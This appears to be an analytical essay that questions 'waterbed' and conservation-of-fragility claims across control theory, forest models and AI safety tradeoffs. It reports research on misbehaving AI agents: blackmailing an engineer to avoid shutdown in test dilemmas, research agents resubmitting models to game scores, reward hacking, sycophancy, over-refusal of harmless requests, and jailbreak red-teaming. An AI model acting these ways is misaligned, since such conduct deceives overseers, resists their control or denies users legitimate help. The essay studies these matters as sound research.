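The final version is better than the earlier design on all three measures. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the system in the table that uses the most computing. Relative to the earlier design, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still far too large to be measurement error.

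The evidence for better robustness is weaker because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the earlier design's rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries and have roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed somewhat in the Claude models protected and in the questions and rewards given to testers. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic's newer filter uses much less compute with no sign of a loss in robustness.

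Cunningham and colleagues changed several of the things in the procedure's third step. Their filter read each answer together with its prompt, which gave it more information and also took it outside the bound for nurses and poisoners, since that bound assumes a decision based only on the prompt. They then used computing more selectively, running a check that needs little computation on all traffic and a more demanding one only on suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first check is a simple calculation on the chatbot's own internal activity, which adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already produced that activity.

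In the last two rows of the table, the final version uses an eighth as much compute as the system before it but refuses more traffic, 0.050 percent instead of 0.036. The higher refusal rate could reflect a real tradeoff or just where Anthropic set the threshold for blocking, since a filter can refuse less if its operator accepts more risk. Filters are easier to compare when they are set to the same refusal rate, and Cunningham and colleagues did this for several of their tests, using a public set of conversations.

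Some of the refused queries may have been dangerous, so the refusal rate is not the same as the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. The vulnerability counts also depend on who does the testing. In the main test of the system whose first check uses little compute, participants found no single attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside that test found such attacks, but only with considerable effort and automated tools.

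### The capability cost of safety training

Unlike filters, which leave the chatbot itself unchanged, safety training can make it worse at other tasks. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. The resulting models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss researchers often call an alignment tax. Mixing in some of the original text-prediction training removed much of this tax, and people liked the answers about as much as before, so the first training method had largely caused the loss.

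Model size also mattered. Researchers at Anthropic reported in the same year that similar training made small models worse on many tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. A loss in performance that disappears in larger models can still matter to someone who has to use a small one, but it isn't a limit on language models in general.

More recent results also suggest that large capability losses are avoidable. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten failures in models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, they found a method that reduced it and left the model able to pass tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. The best method closed 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy, the smallest share, and 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), the largest. The safety gains persisted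 when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

These tests could have missed small losses, because a method failed only if the trained model's whole 95 percent confidence interval on some test fell below the original model's interval. Chen and colleagues also point out that later training on other tasks might undo the safety gains, and that their methods may harm abilities they did not test. An agent that became worse at long coding tasks, for example, might pass all three tests.

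### Whether repairing one failure raises others

The single-failure searches did not measure the other nine failures, so a method that made a model less sycophantic could have made it more deceptive without affecting the method's score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an earlier version of the same paper, describes two further searches that addressed this problem by trying to reduce ten failures at once. The agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Only three of the ten failures (deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty) were also on the list for the single-failure searches. The other seven included misinformation, self-harm and help with harmful activities. An automated auditor held 548 conversations with each trained version and scored it on all ten failures.

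Of the 340 scored versions of the smaller model, 116 improved on all ten failures, as did 141 of the 227 versions of the larger one, so repairing one failure didn't always make another worse. Some versions got slightly worse on one failure while improving on others. Help with harmful activities worsened most often, in 135 versions of the smaller model. Only two versions of the smaller model and none of the larger one got worse on any failure by more than the measurement error.

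The agents found a tradeoff with refusals. The auditor also scored each model from 1 (never) to 10 on how often it refused harmless requests, and the researchers rejected any version that was measurably worse than the original. The combined safety score runs from 0 to 100.

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | Combined safety score | Rating for refusing harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1.01 |
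| Best accepted version | 21.6 | 1.05 |
| Highest-scoring rejected version | 48.0 | 1.87 |

All the rejected versions that scored higher than the best accepted one refused too much. For the larger model, the four highest-scoring versions had also become worse at primary-school arithmetic.

After the best accepted version of each model, the agents tried another 41 versions of the smaller model and 112 of the larger one without improving the frontier. This is some evidence of a limit, but all the attempts came from one kind of agent and changed the models only by further training. Chen and colleagues describe 21.6 as the point where the search stopped, "not a demonstrated limit".

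The tradeoff with refusals may also be movable. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training teaches models to react to harmless cues that appear in harmful requests. For example, a model might learn to refuse questions containing the word "kill", including one about how to kill a frozen computer program. The paper proposes a training method that accounts for these cues, and reports that it balances resisting attacks and answering harmless questions better than earlier methods did. More careful training could remove refusals caused by irrelevant words, so safety does not require them.

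Other experiments have had more mixed results. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give similar answers when the wording or the way of producing the answer changes. They deliberately gave models a particular failure, then applied each method. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, but sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the method, and more often increased.

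Africa and Mani gave each model one failure and measured what happened to that failure, so the increases and decreases occurred in different models. Their results show that a method can help with one problem and worsen another, so developers should test for both. This is not evidence of a waterbed effect, where reducing reward hacking in a model would make that same model more sycophantic.

Part of their explanation concerns methods that produce several answers and train on the one with the highest score. These methods make sycophancy more common if sycophantic answers tend to score higher, and rarer if they score lower. The direction depends on the scoring rule, which the designer can change. However, Africa and Mani found that much of the decrease in reward hacking came from training the models on their own answers, even without selection.

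*Beacon* (2025) describes a "whack-a-mole" effect from adding prompt instructions to reduce sycophancy. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's errors came from being swayed by the user's emotions, so the instructions told the model to avoid this. Its accuracy then fell from 88 to 78.67 percent, and a new type of error appeared.

The percentages suggest that the instructions simply made the targeted problem worse. Errors caused by emotional language rose from 62.5 percent of all errors before the change to 68.75 percent afterwards. Since the total number of errors also rose, these errors went from about 7.5 percent of all answers to about 14.7 percent. There was therefore no gain for the new type of error to offset. A failed repair like this is evidence against that set of instructions, but it provides little evidence about a tradeoff between kinds of error.

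### Improvements that are not real

A weak test can make a frontier seem to move when it hasn't. Chen and colleagues had one group of agents use a single benchmark to reduce prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On three others it closed 69.4 percent, 2 percent and −11.9 percent, where the negative figure means that the model got worse.

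In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three groups of agents each worked with a different benchmark. Each group improved scores on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it had not used was close to zero. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods that closed most of the gap also made the models refuse too many harmless requests. On one of these, methods that failed the check for excessive refusals closed 95.2 percent of the gap, compared with 43.1 percent for those that passed. Without that check, the researchers could have reported a large improvement in safety with no apparent downside.

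Choosing the best of many attempts causes a smaller error. If 150 equally good methods each have a noisy score, the highest will look better than the rest by luck. Some of the agents exploited this by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed. Retesting the winner on new data corrects for this luck.

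Even a real improvement on several benchmarks may not carry over to other situations. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the ranking. The middle-ranked method got a dishonesty score of 5.4 out of 10 and the top method 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. The top method's further gains on the benchmarks did not make the model more honest in the audit. With so few methods audited, this result is suggestive at best.

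*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in agents that misbehave in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test from 22 to 15 percent, and to about 3 percent when the example answers also explained the ethical reasons. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit.

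A very different data set, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice, matched the best results of the test-like training with about a twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on it also did better in the audit. The side effects that Kutasov and colleagues report are other kinds of misaligned behavior, which improved along with the original problem. Their findings do not show whether the training made the model refuse more harmless requests or lose other abilities.

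Training on scenarios like the test also makes the test less useful for detecting the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never used blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Judged by blackmail rate alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

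## Where talk of a waterbed misleads

On a waterbed, pressing down in one place makes another place rise. Claims about AI often leave out any evidence of this causal link. An agent that behaves well on the test it trained for and badly elsewhere can look like a waterbed even if training didn't cause the bad behavior. In the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, nothing shows that training caused the misbehavior elsewhere. It may have removed only the blackmail that the test could detect and left the rest unchanged.

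### Conservation of fragility

The phrase "conservation of fragility" comes from *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (Csete and Doyle, 2002). Doyle is the control theorist who published the 1978 counterexample on LQG control. Csete and Doyle argue that cells and aircraft both use layers of feedback to cope with uncertain surroundings, and that each layer creates new weaknesses. For example, animals that depend on oxygen need elaborate controls to keep it at the right level throughout the body. These steady conditions attract parasites, so the body also needs an immune system, which sometimes attacks the body itself.

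The mathematical part of their argument analyzes a small feedback loop and defines fragility as log|S|, where S is the loop's sensitivity function. Raising the actuator's gain from 0.1 to 10 makes the loop suppress slow disturbances better, but it also raises peak sensitivity from 1.07 to 3.35. The integral of log|S| over frequency is 0 at every gain, so they call net fragility conserved "in this sense".

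The equation describes a linear loop, not the immune system. Nobody has measured parasites and autoimmune disease on a common scale, so nobody knows whether their harms add up to a fixed total. In an endnote, Csete and Doyle add that the equation sometimes becomes an inequality, with a total above zero. They call such cases relatively rare, though the stick and the X-29 are both unstable and so have totals above zero.

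They also distinguish laws, which limit every design, from protocols, which are rules that a designer chose or that evolved. The snap that joins Lego bricks is a protocol. Gluing the bricks makes a toy tougher, but then no one can reuse them, and none of the alternatives they consider beats the snap in every respect. This is an observed tradeoff among a few ways of joining bricks, and someone might still invent a better one. Scientific Computing World, a trade magazine, is less careful and describes a "conservation of robustness" with implications for every robust system.

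### A forest that is robust yet fragile

This literature also studies systems optimised for particular hazards. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* models a forester who plants trees on a grid, knowing where sparks are likely to land. A spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits, so the forester leaves gaps as firebreaks. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees after one spark.

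The highest-yield layouts have many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. These forests lose little when sparks land where expected, but a single tree growing in a firebreak or a change in where sparks land can lead to a very large fire. *Complexity and robustness* (2002), a later account of the theory, calls this behavior "robust yet fragile" and treats it as an inevitable feature of complex systems.

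*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves a version of the model exactly. On a flat surface, the best size for a patch of trees is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the density of sparks there. So if sparks are a thousand times rarer in the north of a forest than in the south, the northern patches should be a hundred times as large.

The table compares three such forests with the same total length of firebreak. Each figure is a share of the whole forest.

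| Layout | Average loss if sparks follow the forecast | Average loss if sparks are equally likely everywhere | Largest possible fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the forecast (patches of 0.1% in the south, 10% in the north) | 0.11% | 5.05% | 10% |
| Equal patches of 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Most firebreaks in the wrong half | 9.99% | 5.05% | 10% |

The forecast-based layout is robust yet fragile, but the forests have no conserved total. Compared with equal patches, the layout saves 0.22 percentage points if the forecast is right and loses 4.72 if sparks are equally likely everywhere. The third forest is worse than equal patches in every column, so its owner could improve every result by switching to equal patches. Carlson and Doyle say that a designer can protect the forest against additional hazards by giving up some yield, but they don't claim a conservation law for this model.

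In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) prevent much of the confusion by defining robustness in terms of a specific system, one of its properties, a set of perturbations and a measure of how much the property changes. Without these, calling a whole system robust can only mean that it handles its tradeoffs well. Alderson and Doyle list Bode's integral beside limits on communication and computation, but say these limits are a poor foundation for a single theory of robustness because each rests on different assumptions.

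An example in *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) shows how much the set of perturbations can matter. A system has several interacting control loops, and the designer's model of it is slightly wrong. The system can tolerate an error of size 2 if the error changes every loop by the same factor, but it may become unstable at a size of 0.004 if the error can also make one loop affect another. No single number describes this system's robustness, so it is hard to see what a conservation law for robustness would conserve here.

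### Claims about chatbots

People who repair AI systems often find another failure soon after fixing one. The GDELT Project's *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* reports that when the project finds a consistent bias in a language model, its developer often fixes it quickly, sometimes within minutes or hours of the report. It warns that such repairs can make models seem safer than they are. The concern is fair, because fixing a reported case is little evidence that unreported cases are fixed too.

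A long series of repairs doesn't show that the number of failures stays the same. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 flaws, and each month users report ten and developers fix them. Users will keep finding new ones for more than eight years, although the total falls every month. To show that a total is conserved, someone would have to choose in advance which failures to count and how much weight to give each, then measure all of them before and after each repair.

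*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) comes closer to doing this. It reduces one kind of bias at a time and measures the effects on other kinds, including religious and gender bias. Some side effects are harmful and others beneficial, but a conservation law would require them to cancel. The study notes that its test set has far fewer items for religion and gender, which may exaggerate the changes there. In the searches by Chen and colleagues, many trained models improved on all ten failures at once.

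Biologists have a similar reason to expect net gains. According to *Degeneracy*, selection can favour a new component that makes an organism more vulnerable to some conditions, as long as it protects against others that are more frequent and harmful.

Reading a law about an average as a prediction of disaster is also a mistake. Csete and Doyle present "rare but catastrophic cascading failures" as a typical feature of highly optimised feedback. They have a good argument that a system that depends on control can fail badly when the control stops working, but the integral alone implies much less. At the lowest gain in their example, the loop never amplifies a disturbance by more than about 7 percent, and the integral is still 0.

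Many claims about safety and usefulness assume that systems are already as good as they can be. Future AGI's *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) says that "helpful and harmless trade" along a frontier, so pushing a model towards one sacrifices some of the other. TianPan.co's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) says that nobody can add safety to a capable model without losing something. Both describe a real problem for developers, but a system that has not reached the frontier can improve on one without losing any of the other.

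*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) tests whether models obey harmful requests and whether they refuse harmless ones. It traces both mistakes to a habit of judging requests by how dangerous the wording sounds instead of by their likely consequences. This suggests that many models could make fewer mistakes of both kinds if they learned to judge consequences better. Cunningham and colleagues' filter also refused less traffic than the earlier design while using far less computing.

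The same caution applies where the term has a precise meaning. *Alternative sum rules and waterbed effects of Lorentz resonator system* (2024) derives an upper limit on the total sound absorption, across wavelengths, of an absorber of fixed thickness. "Waterbed" is appropriate here because the paper specifies the axis (wavelength), the fixed thickness and the limit. But an absorber below the limit can improve at one wavelength without getting worse at another.

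Other arguments equate a missing guarantee, like the missing margin guarantee for LQG controllers, with a harm that has already happened. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that aligning models better with our values may make it easier to realign them with opposing ones. That is a reason to protect models from tampering, but it doesn't show that better-aligned models do more harm.

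The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* argues that "safe" models can make the systems around them more dangerous. It points out that cybersecurity specialists expect people to make mistakes and design systems to cope, and suggests that a focus on making AI models good neglects this lesson. An operator who trusts a model too much might remove other safeguards, but no theorem makes this inevitable, and the operator can avoid the problem by keeping them.

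Combining safeguards helps less when they fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this for seven alignment techniques and seven ways they can fail. If three filters each miss 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1 percent of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, the second and third filters add nothing. Developers can look for techniques that fail in different ways, so neither result is a law about safeguards.

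### Which agents selection would favour

We can't infer from robustness limits alone which kinds of agent will survive. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. A hedged heuristic is a simple rule that leaves a margin for error. Someone might argue that maximizers reduce the effects of the disturbances they expect as far as they can, so a waterbed effect must make them fragile to others. On this argument, evolution, markets or developers would then eliminate the maximizers and keep the hedged heuristics.

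A law that applies equally to every controller can't support this conclusion by itself, because selection acts on differences between agents. The doubling plant, for example, has the same average of ln|S| at a cautious gain of 1.5 as at an ambitious gain of 2.5, so any advantage of one over the other must come from something else.

Suppose an agent must choose a gain of 1.5 or 2.5 before it knows whether the disturbance will be a constant push or one that reverses at each step. With a gain of 1.5, the squared output is 4 in both cases. With a gain of 2.5, it is 0.44 for the constant push and 36 for the alternating one. An agent that minimizes the expected squared output will choose 2.5 only if it thinks the alternating push has a probability below 10 percent.

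If the maximizer believes this probability is 1 percent and is right, its average squared output is 0.8, compared with 4 for a cautious agent that always uses 1.5. If the maximizer believes 1 percent but the true probability is 30 percent, its average is 11.1 and the cautious agent's is still 4. The cautious agent does better in the second case because the maximizer's belief is wrong.

One premise that could complete the argument is therefore that the maximizer's model of the world is wrong. Recht notes that PID controllers work on systems that engineers have barely specified, while optimal control needs a much more precise description. *Optimality, technology and fragility* (2017), a post on Piekniewski's blog, describes how sturdy Soviet tools were. One explanation it gives is that factories couldn't control the quality of their steel, so designers added extra margin. But a maximizer that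 knew how much the steel varied would have added margin too. So model error favours heuristics mainly when maximizers underestimate how wrong their models could be.

Limited computation is another possible premise. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), Recht argues that exact optimal control is out of reach for most problems with many steps. When measurements are uncertain, the problems are at best PSPACE-complete, so no known fast method solves all of them, and some are undecidable, so no algorithm can. A supposed maximizer is therefore only approximating, and it is hard to know what it is doing. This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behavior by assuming it maximizes perfectly. It is a weaker argument for heuristics, because they are approximations too. These results also concern the hardest cases, so they don't show which agent does better in the cases that occur in practice.

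Selection can also eliminate agents for taking risks that are good on average. Newman and colleagues mention a gambler who maximizes expected winnings and is certain to go broke eventually. Suppose a bet doubles the stake with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise loses it. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the gambler has only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left after ten rounds. A gambler who stakes a fifth of their money each time never loses all of it. This rule, which looks like a hedged heuristic, maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, so selection here favours one maximizer over another.

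Newman and colleagues are unsure which kind of design natural selection would produce in their forest model. It might simply maximize yield, but more cautious designs survive rare events better, so selection might favor them over long periods. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that selection, which is slow but acts on real outcomes, can correct faster optimizers that pursue a biased goal. If this is right, successful systems may contain both maximizers and a process that removes the ones with bad goals.

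### The objective and the maximizing

The best defence of the heuristics is that optimising for a narrow class of disturbances produces fragility outside it, which doesn't require a conservation law. The forest planted for the forecast is an example, and the bandit algorithms that Fan and Glynn studied have rare but very large losses for a related reason. Recht argues that minimising cost alone produces a low-cost but fragile result. Designers therefore have to write everything else they care about into the cost, the constraints or the method of solution.

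This is mostly an argument about the objective. Newman and colleagues tested what happens when the forester keeps maximizing but has a different goal. Instead of the average yield, the forester maximizes the average of

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

where s is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1 this is the same as maximizing yield for a given length of firebreak. Lower values of α give more weight to large fires, and when α is below 0, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

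On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield was 0.904 for the ordinary maximizer, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. With this small loss in yield, large fires became much rarer and fires that burn the whole forest disappeared. The forest had been vulnerable to these fires because the original objective gave them no extra weight.

Newman and colleagues also conjecture that the cautious design would be more robust to flawed firebreaks and unexpected sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. They note that caution could reduce performance more in other models. In the three-forest example, a maximizer designed to minimize the size of the largest possible fire would plant equal patches, so it would be robust to any change in where sparks land.

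Maximizing still contributes to the problem, because it removes any margin that the objective doesn't reward. A less thorough forester might have left extra firebreaks in the north by accident. Carlson and Doyle find that small changes to a randomly planted forest don't change its pattern of fires, though it yields much less at high densities. They also describe backing off from the peak yield as a common engineering strategy.

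Leaving something out of the objective therefore tends to matter more when an agent maximizes harder. If people can't list everything they care about, they have a reason to prefer agents that optimize less aggressively, or objectives that reward keeping a margin. How strong this reason is depends on how much the objective leaves out and how much keeping the margin reduces performance.

### From metaphor to test

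Even where no total is conserved, the waterbed is a useful reminder to check whether solving one problem has exposed or created another. Alderson and Doyle argue that very reliable digital hardware has shifted failures from components to software. The Ariane 5 rocket had a backup flight computer to protect against hardware failure. On its first flight, both computers failed because they had the same software error, and the rocket was lost.

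*Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) describes another way failures can move. When an organism corrects the errors of its components, natural selection puts less pressure on those components, so they may become less reliable. Something similar could happen to a chatbot if a good filter gives its developers less reason to improve the model behind it. The developers can check for this by testing the model with the filter turned off.

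Recht argues that nonlinearity seldom makes control easier, so a robustness problem in a simple linear system should make designers worry about complicated ones. This is a good reason to check complicated systems for the problem, but it doesn't prove that they have it. Khargonekar and colleagues, for example, used periodic controllers to avoid a limit that applied to all time-invariant ones.

A vague idea can also become a useful hypothesis when researchers specify the system, the changes and the measure of sensitivity, as Nayak, Salim and colleagues did in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2008). They asked whether the control of cell division is robust yet fragile. They ran many randomised simulations of three mathematical models of the process to measure how sensitive each model was to changes in its parts. The fragile mechanisms they identified included targets of drugs in clinical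 cancer trials.

TianPan.co's claim that nobody can add safety without losing something needs the same treatment. TianPan.co itself recommends comparing how often users complete their tasks with and without the safeguards, and counting wrongly blocked requests separately for each type of content. With illustrative numbers, a testable version would be:

> For this chatbot, any filter that adds at most 5 percent to computing costs and stops 95 percent of these 1,000 attacks will lower task completion in these 10,000 ordinary sessions by at least one percentage point.

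A single filter that does better would refute this.

The claim that optimized agents are robust yet fragile could become a prediction about coding agents:

> Among agents trained for different lengths of time on projects with reliable tests, those that score higher on such projects will score lower on a set of projects with misleading tests that was chosen before training.

If longer training improves both scores, the prediction is wrong. If the prediction holds, the researchers can train a second group for the same lengths of time with a reward that also penalises rare, serious mistakes. If these agents do well on both sets of tests, the original objective was probably the cause. If they also get worse on the misleading tests as training continues, the cause may be optimizing too hard, or something that both objectives leave out.
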